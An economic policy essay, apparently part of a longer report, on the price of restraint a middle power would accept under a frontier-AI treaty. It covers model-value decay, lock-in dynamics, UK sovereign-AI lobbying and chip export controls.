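In the last row, the state would choose the smaller programme anyway, so a ban on frontier systems costs it nothing. Banning the smaller programme as well costs even the state that could never have led more than $500 billion.

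These large losses assume that the state can't import a model as good as the one it would build. If it can download one, the value of imports (M) rises to N, and building a near-frontier system adds nothing. In the last row, only $220 billion of the gain would then depend on reaching the frontier. A 10% chance of that is worth $22 billion, far less than the programme costs. The right to build near-frontier AI can therefore be worth nothing even when the AI itself is very valuable. This holds only as long as somebody keeps releasing good models, and a treaty that stopped everyone from training them would end the supply.

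### How fast value falls with delay

One way to estimate N is to ask how quickly a system loses value as it falls behind the best. If the value halves with every further half-life of delay, then

share of value kept = (1/2)^(lag / half-life)

Open models trailed the frontier by an average of four months in early 2026 on Epoch AI's measure, or perhaps seven months counting unreleased models. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget might trail by about two years.

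| Value halves every | Kept at a 4-month lag | Kept at a 7-month lag | Kept at a 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 89% | 82% | 50% |
| 1 year | 79% | 67% | 25% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% | 6% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% | 0.4% |

Nobody has measured the half-life, and it surely differs between uses. A model that translates tax forms is nearly as useful after a better one comes out, but a model that looks for flaws in an enemy's software may not be. Suppose half of a country's AI use has a half-life of two years and the other half three months. A model four months behind the frontier then retains 64% of its value, and a model two years behind retains 25%. Someone who fitted a single half-life to the four-month figure would expect only about 7% to be left after two years. Even a model that is far behind is therefore worth having for the uses that lose value slowly.

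### Using AI well without inventing it

Businesses already use models behind the frontier for a great deal of work. Fireworks, a company that mainly runs open models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day when Cloutier and colleagues wrote, twice the volume OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March. Open models cost a fraction as much to use, and Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that models will become a commodity. Token counts are a poor measure of value, though, because a customer may send millions of routine documents to a cheap model and save its hardest problems for an expensive one.

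If models do become a commodity, leading will also be less profitable. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* describes model developers as having customers who can switch at once and monopoly suppliers. It predicts that most of the profit will go to hardware makers and the businesses that use models. A middle power that hoped to fund its frontier programme by selling access would then earn less than it planned, which lowers F.

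The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that nations gained more from past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies than by being first to invent them. In his account, the United States rose in the late nineteenth century because it trained many engineers who could put new machinery to use, although Germany led in some of the most advanced science.

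Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, reach a similar conclusion about AI. They think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting AI to their governments and economies. However, they mean frontier AI, which middle powers would have to import. Their argument supports giving up on building the best models, but it doesn't show that a country could do without them. Ding's history doesn't show this either, because countries that adopted electricity late could buy much the same generators as everyone else, whereas a country cut off from frontier AI would be adopting an inferior product.

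### Where an older model loses

Some uses of AI are contests, in which a model's worth depends on how it compares with what the other side has. In *Import Imperatives*, an essay on why middle powers should buy American AI, Leicht expects such contests to spread. In high-frequency trading, firms already spend heavily to be microseconds faster. If AI makes other markets as competitive, a company with a slightly worse model could lose its customers to a foreign rival. People using better AI than officials have could also swamp governments with regulatory filings and legal challenges.

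Security is the strongest example. Leicht expects criminals and hostile states to have nearly the best models, because they will steal models, bypass safeguards or use open models. A defender with an older model could then miss flaws that an attacker finds. How much this matters depends on who repairs the software. If American companies use the newest models to fix products sold worldwide, a country with older models is partly protected, but those fixes wouldn't cover its own military systems.

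A delay of a few months can matter more in AI than it often does in other research, because AI research moves much faster. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. Forethought imagines an outcome in which the United States produces 99% of the world's output. In such a world, a model that stayed four months behind the frontier would be worth less every year, because AI would improve more in each four-month period.

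### When a lead becomes permanent

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, works out when an early lead fades and when it reinforces itself. A country has a decisive economic advantage if its lead keeps growing and nothing a follower can realistically do will restore the balance in time to matter. The model assumes AI that can do any human job. It tracks the gaps between two economies, a leader and a follower, in the quality of their AI (x), how widely they use it (z) and their hardware. Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means they are equal.

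Copying and competition shrink the gaps. But a country that uses AI more widely learns more about how to improve it, and better AI is easier to spread. If there is enough hardware and the leader's initial head start is over, then

yearly change in x = βz − ax

yearly change in z = ρx − bz

Here a and b are the rates at which the two gaps would close on their own. β is how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how much better technology widens its use. If a and b are positive, the leader pulls away for good when

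βρ > ab

Suppose each gap would close at 20% a year on its own, so that ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than ab, and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than ab, and the gaps eventually grow by about 10% a year, even though the follower copies as fast as before.

Sytsma finds two other routes to a permanent lead. If better AI speeds up research on the next AI enough to outweigh copying, a becomes negative. The technology gap then widens by itself, and in this model no follower catches up. The other route runs through hardware. When chips limit how much AI each side can use, the richer leader buys more of them, uses more AI and learns more from it. If investment responds quickly, this is enough for a permanent lead when

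βμ > a(c − μ)

where μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware, and c is how fast a hardware lead would fade.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, each time with different values for these quantities. The follower was on course to catch up in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower. In the rest, the leader pulled away slowly and ended only about 30% richer on average.

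These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not odds. The range for the rate at which a technology gap widens or closes by itself was 62.5% on the widening side. Runs with a self-widening gap produced 96% of the hundredfold leads. By a rough calculation from these figures, about 78% of those runs ended in a hundredfold lead, compared with about 5% of the others. In this model, a follower's future depends mostly on whether AI research speeds itself up faster than competitors can copy the results.

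A middle power also differs from Sytsma's follower because it may be able to buy the leader's AI. Even if it can't, x is only part of what makes the leader richer. When investment adjusts quickly, the income gap is x + z, so a country with worse AI can be just as rich if it uses that AI more widely. This is close to Ding's argument, and it holds as long as x stays small. If x grows every year, a country will eventually run out of ways to use its older models more widely.

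The model also applies to agreements that expire. Sytsma tested what happened if the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich before restricting the leader's hardware and slowing its research. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold lead, the strongest version of this response prevented that lead in 93% of those where AI research didn't speed itself up, but in only 12% of those where it did. If AI research does speed itself up, a state that agreed to hold back for ten years while others continued might get its freedom back too late to use it, so it should ask for about as much as it would for a permanent ban.

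### Carnegie's four scenarios

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) sort these possibilities into four scenarios, based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the frontier premium. The premium is the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives.

Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. Access to huge amounts of computing power drives the gains, the leading companies stop others from distilling their models, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict the best systems, as it did briefly in June 2026. Winter-Levy thinks the best option for some middle powers may be to control something in the supply chain that the leaders need. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's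 AI taskforce, is less hopeful, arguing that a country can use such leverage only if it can withstand American retaliation, including in unrelated areas.

Judging by the names of the other scenarios, Tiered Access seems to describe a large premium with slow progress, Transform or Die a small premium with fast progress, and Adopt for Advantage a small premium with slow progress. Each combination affects the price of restraint differently.

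| Progress | Frontier premium | What would help a middle power most | What its restraint should cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Small | Spreading cheap models through its economy | Very little, if it can keep using them |
| Fast | Small | Reorganising firms and ministries quickly enough to use each new model | Little, unless the agreement cuts it off from newer models |
| Slow | Large | Long-term contracts for the best models | Mostly secure access, which it has time to negotiate |
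| Fast | Large | Control of something the leaders need | Guaranteed access or limits on the leaders, since money may not be enough |

Winter-Levy notes that the two variables are connected, since progress that depends on computing power could both be fast and favour the leading country. The world may also move from one scenario to another. A state that signed when the premium was small could find a few years later that it had given up its option for far too little. A state might reasonably accept a low price now in return for the right to renegotiate if the premium passes an agreed level.

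Foreign policy experts disagree about how concentrated frontier AI will be. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, surveyed more than 350 people. Of these, 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier models in 2035, and the other 54% expected dozens. Only 10% gave answers near the middle of the scale, so the average answer would describe a future that few of them expect.

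### Is a fast follower any use?

Together, Leicht's essays describe a dilemma for middle powers. If the United States keeps selling access to its best models, a country can import a better model than it could build. If the United States stops selling access because those models have become so powerful, a model built at home will be too far behind to replace them. N − M in the formula is small in both cases, because M is high while access is open, and N falls along with M when access closes.

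N falls because a developer that can't use the newest models can't distil them either. If this lengthens its lag from four months to a year, then with a half-life of six months, the share of the frontier's value that it keeps drops from 63% to 25%. Leicht concludes that if the frontier is decisive and the United States is unreliable, the only sure protection is a frontier system of one's own. Middle powers have the most to gain from reaching the frontier in that case, but they are also least likely to reach it.

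*Against Comparative Advantage* replies that a home-built model need not replace the best one. Imports would remain the priority, and the home model would be an "always-on fallback" for times when access is severely limited. The essay adds that access is rarely all or nothing, since a supplier can ration use or slow the service down. A fallback helps in such disputes even if nobody switches to it. If imported AI is worth $100 billion a year to a country and the fallback is worth $60 billion, a supplier can charge at most $40 billion a year before the country does better by switching.

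The reply is convincing for hospitals, tax offices and other essential services, which mainly need a model that works. It is less convincing for the uses the essay is mainly about, those "where marginal differences in capability matter", because that is where an older model does worst.

A country could also keep a downloaded open model as its fallback. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a long cut-off, during which essential services that depend on AI would lose $200 billion. A home-built model that prevented the whole loss would be worth $40 billion, more than the $25 billion cost of the smaller programme. But if a downloaded model would prevent $160 billion of the loss, the home-built one adds only 20% of the remaining $40 billion loss, or $8 billion, and less if the programme might fail.

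The downloaded model may not suit every use. The essay warns that Chinese open models could contain hidden backdoors, which researchers still cannot reliably detect. A ministry might accept that risk for translation but not for military planning. A home-built model is worth most to a state with many sensitive uses that don't need the best AI.

The essay also casts doubt on experts' ability to judge what a country will be good at. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea, which lacked the ore and a large home market, against making steel. By 1981 the Bank was calling the Korean company POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. However, POSCO is one success chosen in hindsight, and steelmaking changed more slowly than AI does.

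Leicht accepts part of the case for a fallback. He suggests that a group of close allies keep one fast follower among them, as European countries might do with Mistral. If five countries split the $25 billion programme equally, each would pay $5 billion. An agreement that let such a group keep its fast follower would leave the members with most of the protection, so it could offer them much less compensation than an agreement that banned all fast followers.

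Leicht worries most about what governments do once they have a national champion. Staying just behind the frontier may cost more each year, while most of the revenue goes to the leaders. Ministers who have spent hundreds of millions on a champion are reluctant to admit that it is failing, and they may make public bodies use its products to keep it alive. Leicht jokes that French officials start meetings by spending five minutes logging into a state-backed video service that doesn't work, and then phone each other. A programme that led a country to use worse AI throughout its economy could easily have a negative value, in which case the country would benefit from a treaty that prevented it.

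The leaders may still want to prevent a state from building models just behind the frontier. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leicht considered an open-source developer that always stayed about four months behind. This would give the United States only four months to prepare for each dangerous new ability before everyone had it. It would also threaten the revenue of American AI companies. Washington might therefore pay for a state's agreement to ban near-frontier models even if that state had no chance of taking the lead.

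### Evidence that would narrow the range

Researchers could measure half-lives directly. They could give two matched groups of companies, or two teams defending the same network, models released four months apart and compare the results. If the team with the older model achieved a share s of what the other did, then

half-life = lag × ln 2 / ln(1/s)

A team that did 70% as well with a model four months older would imply a half-life of about eight months. Researchers would have to repeat the test with longer lags and for many kinds of work. In security tests, the attackers should also have the newer model, since an older one may look adequate for defense until attackers use a better one.

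Prices are also evidence of the frontier premium. If customers pay ten times as much for the best model as for one released four months earlier, and keep doing so after trying both, the premium is large for their work. If they switch to cheaper models whenever they can, it is small. Revenue by type of task would be more informative than the total number of tokens.

To find out whether a lag is stable, researchers would need to know what the leaders have before they release it. Sytsma recommends watching how quickly countries adopt AI, how much they invest in hardware, and how much they learn from using AI. Audited figures on how much the leading companies' newest models speed up their research would help even more, because the simulations depend heavily on that speedup.

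Economic growth would eventually show whether countries that import AI and use it widely can keep pace with those that build it. But Sytsma warns that a country that waits for definitive proof of another's permanent lead may be too late to respond. A government negotiating today would have to set the price of its restraint using earlier, weaker signs.

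## Why governments overvalue programmes with long odds

A government may ask for more than the formula gives because it misjudges its odds, or because it wants something from the programme other than reaching the frontier. A negotiator can use better information to bring down the price if the government has misjudged its odds, but that won't persuade a government that mainly wants the laboratories, contracts and jobs.

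### How people weigh small chances

People tend to treat small chances as larger than they are. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 25 graduate students to choose between imaginary gambles and sure sums of money. A 1% chance of $200 has an expected value of $2, but the typical student thought it was worth about $10. To describe such choices, Tversky and Kahneman replaced each probability p with a weight:

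w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. They estimated γ at 0.61 for gains, which gives too much weight to chances below about a third and too little to larger ones. The table applies these weights to the chance of reaching the frontier in the $60 billion example and changes nothing else. Values are in billions of dollars.

| Actual chance | Weight | Option's value at the actual chance | Option's value at the weight |
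|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 0 | 81 |
| 2% | 8.1% | 10 | 132 |
| 5% | 13.2% | 70 | 233 |
| 10% | 18.6% | 170 | 343 |

A government that thought this way would start the programme at odds of one in a thousand rather than 1.5%. The effect is much weaker for a $500 billion programme, where the threshold falls only from 23.5% to about 16%. Overweighting makes cheap long shots attractive, as it does with lottery tickets, but most of the odds estimated so far are still too low to justify a full-sized frontier programme. The table also leaves out loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman found that losses weigh about twice as heavily as equal gains, which would make a government more reluctant to risk the money.

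These findings may not carry over to states. The students knew the exact odds, while ministers hear words like "ambitious" and "unrealistic". People who learn the odds from experience often give rare events too little weight instead of too much. Governments also have officials whose job is to correct such errors. The British Treasury, for example, has told departments to add as much as 200% to early cost estimates for equipment and development projects.

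On the other hand, politicians don't seem to reason better than other people. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and found them at least as prone to common errors as ordinary citizens. That makes overweighting plausible in a cabinet, but nobody has estimated γ for one, and the figure of 5.5 that a negotiator might multiply a state's odds by comes from 25 students.

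### Optimism and money already spent

There is better evidence that large projects go worse than planned. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) draws on a database of more than 16,000 projects. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. IT projects cost 73% more than planned on average. An overrun of that size would raise the cost in the worked example from $60 billion to $104 billion and the threshold from 1.5% to 3.7%. A state with a 2% chance would then have nothing to sell, although the option was worth $10 billion under its own plan.

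Most late and expensive projects still produce something useful, so these figures do not directly show how often projects fail. But delay does more damage to an AI project than to a railway project, because the AI frontier keeps moving.

Experts can be too optimistic even when they have nothing to gain. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, veterans of the American nuclear programme, wrote that any well-industrialised society with enough talent, money and determination could build a bomb in under three years. Hymans cites this as an example of thinking only about technology. Most of the states that started after 1970 already had years of experience with a research reactor, yet they were no faster than the pioneers. Outsiders make the same mistake, and Hymans thinks exaggerated estimates of what states could build encouraged the Iraq War. In an AI negotiation, the paying side would offer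 too much if it overestimated a state's chance of reaching the frontier.

Some optimism is probably deliberate. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. Honest mistakes should go in both directions and shrink with practice, so they concluded that promoters were misleading the people who approved the money. But selection could explain part of the pattern. If governments approve the projects that look cheapest, they will mostly pick ones with underestimated costs, even if every estimate was honest.

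Money already spent can also raise the price, sometimes for a good reason. Suppose a state with a 1% chance has spent 40 of the 60. The expected gain is 20 + 30, or 50, and finishing costs only 20 more, so the option is now worth 30, although the programme was not worth starting. The state can fairly ask for 30. Suppose it then learns that it has no chance of reaching the frontier and only a 10% chance of a near-frontier system. Finishing would cost 20 for an expected gain of 10, so the option is worth nothing. A government that still wants its 40 back is making the sunk-cost error. Sheffer and colleagues found that politicians were more likely than other people to keep investing in something because they had already paid for it.

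### Who gains when the programme fails

A company that builds a data centre for a national AI programme gets paid whether or not the programme reaches the frontier. Laboratories get computing time and staff, firms that need chips get subsidised access to them, telecoms companies sell network capacity, and ministries get bigger budgets. If suppliers keep a tenth of a $60 billion programme as profit, they earn $6 billion whether p is 10% or zero.

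Taxpayers have much less reason to organise than the companies seeking contracts. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. The £20 billion that British executives asked for in September 2026 comes to about £290 per person. Few people would campaign against that, but a company hoping for a £500 million contract can employ lobbyists for years.

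The people likely to benefit from such a programme also know the most about the subject. Somebody who can judge whether a country could train a large model probably works for an organisation that would like to help train it. A minister will therefore have trouble finding enough advisers with no stake in the answer.

Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) describes this process as one of three explanations for the spread of nuclear weapons, alongside security threats and the pursuit of status. In his domestic-politics model, scientists in state laboratories like weapons work because it is technically exciting and brings in money and prestige. They find allies in the armed forces and among politicians, encourage alarm about foreign threats, and control much of the information leaders use to decide.

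India's Homi Bhabha advised the government on atomic energy and ran the organisation that would have built a bomb. In October 1964, shortly before China's first nuclear test, he said that India could explode a device within 18 months of deciding to. After the test he told radio listeners that a ten-kiloton explosion would cost about $350,000. That figure came from American estimates and left out the reactors and the plutonium plant. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri did not want a bomb, but agreed to let the scientists study "peaceful" explosions. Bhabha died in 1966, and his successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed the work. India tested its first device in 1974, almost ten years after Bhabha's estimate.

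Bhabha's estimates were far too low, and the project's fortunes depended heavily on who ran the laboratories. However, India had lost a war to China in 1962 and had good reason to worry about a Chinese bomb. Bhabha may have exaggerated how easily India could respond to that threat. India eventually succeeded, so its case is better evidence that scientists can keep a programme on the agenda than that such programmes are a waste.

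### The United Kingdom in 2026

Britain's government has spent money on AI independence without officially trying to lead. Its £500 million Sovereign AI programme invests in start-ups. The UK Sovereign AI Fund offers each company up to £10 million in equity, up to a million chip-hours of computing, fast visas and government contracts. The fund's website says "the UK does not need to build every model". In June 2026 Keir Starmer's government added a £1.1 billion package for AI hardware (Koopman, 2026, *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race*). Of this, £750 million is for a national supercomputer and British chips, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*.

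On the day of that announcement, Cosine, a London AI company, presented a consortium to design Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) lists 13 members, including three banks, several defence companies, BT and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research. The members signed a memorandum to help define the model's uses, security and governance, but Cosine's announcement mentions no money from them. The computing time comes from the Sovereign AI programme, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026).

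Lumen is a frontier model in name only. Cosine plans to enlarge an existing design and train it for 500,000 chip-hours on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that could supply them in about four days if it did nothing else. At the generous rate that Scher and colleagues assume for similar chips, this comes to about 1.8×10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Cosine may get more out of that compute by building on a model someone else has trained, and a bank may care more about keeping its data at home than about having the best model. But half a million chip-hours would cost only a few million dollars to rent, so Lumen is no test of whether Britain could catch up.

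Four days after the consortium's launch, Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two best models. British officials spent a weekend asking for an exemption and were told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3* reports that the models came back after eighteen days. Vodafone's business division joined the consortium in July, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*.

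In September technology executives asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, for at least £20 billion over five years in a letter coordinated by Cosine. *Resilience or reliance* (Koopman, 2026) reports that they also wanted a government plan within 90 days and a ten-year strategy with support from all parties. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the money could come as public investment, purchase guarantees and investment alongside private companies, and would go mainly to computing, power, data centres and networks. The signatories also wanted backing for British models and a faster route to government contracts.

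| Organisation | Part in the campaign | What it could gain even if no British model reaches the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Leads the consortium and coordinated the letter | Public computing time, funding and government customers |
| BT and Telefónica Tech | In the consortium and signed the letter | Contracts for networks and data centres |
| Leonardo | In the consortium and signed the letter | Defence contracts |
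| HPE, which built Isambard-AI | Signed the letter | Sales of supercomputers |
| Kainos, Sopra Steria and PA Consulting | Signed the letter | Government IT and consulting work |
| HSBC, Lloyds and NatWest | In the consortium | A model they can run privately, and a stronger position with American suppliers |
| Alan Turing Institute | In the consortium | A larger role in national AI research |

The last column is an inference from what these organisations do, and a firm that profits from a policy can still be right about it. Their influence on expert opinion is easier to see. When SC Media UK explained the government's plan to businesses, its experts came from PA Consulting, which signed the letter, and from companies that sell data centres, security and IT services. One of them, Tristan Shortland of the IT company Infinity Group, was more cautious, saying that "sovereignty doesn't automatically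 create capability".

Foreign companies hope to benefit too. *Cohere triples its London base* (Young 2026) reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere is expanding its office because it expects British demand for sovereign AI. *Who owns the future?* (Darling 2026) used freedom of information requests to show that more than a third of the companies the Sovereign AI fund had backed by July were American-owned. In *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding* (Benaich 2025), the investor Nathan Benaich objected to the label itself, pointing out that a $20 billion "sovereign" project in the United Arab Emirates relied entirely on American chips and software.

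None of this shows that the British government has misjudged its odds of reaching the frontier. Even the executives' request, at about $27 billion, is roughly a twentieth of what Leicht estimates a competitive programme would cost. The British case shows how companies can unite behind the word "frontier" while asking mostly for things that don't depend on reaching it.

### The case for a programme that never leads

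A government can reasonably want those other things. Let S be the value of everything a programme yields whether or not it produces a good model. The forgone option is then

O = p(F − M) + q(N − M) + S − C

In the $60 billion example, a state with a 1% chance of reaching the frontier falls $10 billion short of breaking even. If the programme's other benefits, S, are worth $15 billion, the programme is worth $5 billion overall, and the state can fairly ask for that much in return for restraint. Four kinds of benefit could make up S.

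Skills are probably the most important. Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) argued that companies that do their own research are better at recognising and using other people's discoveries. Engineers who have trained a large model should likewise be better at judging what to buy, adapting it and noticing when it fails. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) also recommends partnerships that give Britain knowledge as well as access to today's tools.

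Work on a national programme can also help the rest of the economy. Doubleword, a company founded by British university researchers, tripled the efficiency of running AI models on Isambard-AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). The company now has a £2 million contract to provide open models to the government on British computers, and aims to halve the cost per unit of AI output. Other users could benefit from these savings even if Britain never trains a leading model.

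The events of June made the third benefit, a fallback, look more valuable. Shortly before the cut-off, Europe 2031's scenario had placed Britain in the top tier of American allies because of its intelligence ties, according to New Statesman (2026). Those ties did not get it an exemption. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes American policy as volatile and increasingly ad hoc, which is a good reason for an ally to want some AI that nobody else can switch off.

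A programme may also strengthen a country's position in negotiations. After Britain tested hydrogen bombs in 1957 and 1958, the United States agreed to resume the nuclear cooperation it had ended in 1946. Britain's arsenal never matched America's, but its scientists had shown they could contribute. An AI programme could similarly earn a state early access to models or a say in safety rules.

But S should be no higher than what the state would pay to get the same benefits another way. Suppose the programme's skills and spillovers are worth 15, but grants to universities and help for businesses would produce the same benefits for 5. S is then 5, because that is all the programme saves the state. At a 1% chance of reaching the frontier, the programme is still 5 short of breaking even. If an agreement allows the cheaper measures, signing it costs the state nothing.

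Cheaper measures exist for most of these benefits. Doubleword's contract provides a basic fallback for a tiny fraction of the cost of a national model, although open models have the security problems discussed earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading companies' models before release without building any of its own, so a country can get some early access through expertise in testing. The hydrogen bomb is harder for the critics to explain, because Britain got cooperation by coming close to the frontier, but a programme that fell far short might not get any.

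### Telling the motives apart

One way to find out what a government wants from a programme is to see whether support for it falls when experts lower its odds. If the government cares only about reaching the frontier, a fall in p from 10% to 2% should cut its price for restraint in the $60 billion example from 170 to 10. If the price barely moves, the government either doesn't believe the new estimate or wants something else from the programme.

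Governments often keep a programme but change its goal, as South Korea did when it aimed for China's level instead of America's. Similarly, the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British government, concluded in *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry* that Britain was unlikely ever to catch up across the whole chip industry, and recommended investing in the fastest-growing part of it.

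A new goal can be a sensible response to bad news or a way to protect a budget, and outsiders cannot tell which. A government could make this easier to judge by deciding in advance what would end the programme, such as having no model within a year of the frontier after three years of full funding. Supporters who expect the programme to succeed should be willing to accept some limit of this kind, so those who reject every limit probably value the spending more than the result.

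Negotiators could also offer the coalition the same computing time, research posts and contracts, on condition that nobody uses them to train a frontier model. Any group that wanted those benefits should agree, while one that refuses may want the frontier itself or independence, or may be bargaining. Negotiators would therefore learn more from a real offer than from a survey.

Much of the British coalition would probably accept. Kainos, one of the signatories, writes in *What does Sovereign AI mean in a UK context?* that making chips in Britain isn't practical and that the country should aim for "assured access" to computing. George Williamson, who heads the Alan Turing Institute, told the Guardian that Britain needs some AI it can use without permission. But *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) also quotes him saying that Britain can be ambitious "without trying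 to copy what frontier labs are doing". He said his institute could build smaller models for start-ups, so it would gain work from this approach.

The government's independent advisers seem to want much the same. In July, the Council for Science and Technology asked for investment in skills and data and for trusted access to leading models, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan*. The council has less to gain than the companies do, so its advice is some evidence that the case for these benefits isn't just lobbying.

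Others would be harder to satisfy. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that British hosting and open models give a country "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty" while foreign companies control the most capable models. Somebody who believes that would not accept data centres as a substitute. Cosine might also refuse, because Lumen is its product. A ban on frontier systems alone would not affect Lumen, but Lumen could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

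### Paying the coalition as well as the treasury

An agreement that would make a country better off can still fail at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game in which leaders must reach a deal abroad that enough people at home will approve. Suppose a state with a 1% chance of reaching the frontier is offered access to AI worth 10 more than what it could buy elsewhere. Its option is worth nothing, so by the formula it should sign at once. But if the better access goes to hospitals and small businesses, while the programme's suppliers lose the 6 they expected to earn, the suppliers will lobby against the deal.

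The government could settle this without foreign money. The programme would have lost it 10 on average, so it could pay the suppliers their 6 and still be 4 better off, before counting the better access. But voters may object to paying companies for work they won't do, and the companies may not trust the treasury to keep paying. If so, the state's negotiators would ask the other side for the 6. Even an accurate forecast would not remove this demand, because it doesn't come from different beliefs about the odds.

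The paying side can often meet such demands in kind. Sagan suggested offering other sources of work and prestige to people who might otherwise favour nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Under an AI agreement, the paying side could similarly reserve computing time for national laboratories, hire local telecoms companies to run data centres, and invite the state's researchers to work on safety testing.

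Unlike cash to the treasury, these payments keep engineers, chips and suppliers together, so the state could restart its programme faster if it left the agreement. Inspectors would have to check how the laboratories used their computing time. The payments could also encourage companies in other countries to press for national programmes of their own. An early agreement would limit both problems, because it would come before the government had spent billions and before many companies had planned their business around the programme.

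## Export controls as a substitute for compensation

A leading state can pay others not to build frontier AI, or it can make building harder. If it refuses to sell the chips needed for training, another state's programme becomes less likely to succeed and more expensive, so the freedom to try is worth less. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022, and has sometimes restricted sales to friendly countries. In June 2026 it cut foreigners off from two American models, and politicians in many allied countries concluded that their countries needed more AI of their own.

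### How controls lower the price, and how they can raise it

In the $60 billion example, a state with a 2% chance of reaching the frontier has an option worth 10. If chip controls halved its odds, the programme would lose 10 on average, so the option would be worth nothing. The option would also be worthless if buying from smugglers or renting through middlemen raised the state's costs by a quarter, because the programme would then lose 5.

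The saving is larger when the state has better odds. Halving a 10% chance cuts the option's value from 170 to 70. But controls can't reduce an option that is already worth nothing, as it is for nearly every middle power if a programme costs $500 billion and needs a 23.5% chance to be worth starting.

Controls can also make the option more valuable, because its value depends on how good imported AI is. A government that has lost its chip supply may expect to lose access to models next. Suppose this expectation lowers the value it places on imports by 500. The gain from reaching the frontier then rises from 2,000 to 2,500, but the gain from a near-frontier system rises only from 100 to 200, because that system also gets worse without the best models to distil.

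| Case | p(F − M) | q(N − M) | C | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls, p = 2% | 40 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Controls raise costs by a quarter | 40 | 30 | 75 | 0 (the sum is −5) |
| Controls halve p to 1% | 20 | 30 | 60 | 0 (the sum is −10) |
| Controls halve p and imports become unreliable | 25 | 60 | 60 | 25 |

Most of the increase in the last row comes from the near-frontier system. The state would do even better with the smaller programme, which costs 25 and aims only for a near-frontier system, because its net value is 60 − 25 = 35. The state would then lose nothing from a ban on frontier systems alone, but would lose 35 from a ban that also covered near-frontier systems, compared with 10 before the controls.

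A fall of 500 is large, equal to the expected loss from a one-in-five chance of a permanent cut-off that would cost the country 2,500. If N keeps falling four-fifths as much as M, imports would have to lose about 290 in value before the full programme was worth more than it was without controls. A leading state can therefore save money with chip controls as long as other governments still trust it to supply models.

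### What chip controls have done to China

China is the main target of the American controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes them as expanding "in fits and starts". BIS loosened them in January 2026, when it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, links this change to President Trump's offer to allow such sales in return for 25% of the revenue.

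China has received only about a tenth of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, yet its developers are just months behind the frontier. A lag this short is compatible with effective controls, because the lag formula for followers whose budgets keep growing implies that even large cuts in compute would add only months. If training gets ten times cheaper each year and budgets grow fivefold, halving a follower's compute adds about two months to its lag, and cutting it by 90% adds about seven. A few months make little difference to a country that wants a useful model, but they can keep a developer from ever taking the lead. Chip controls therefore probably lower p more than they lower q.

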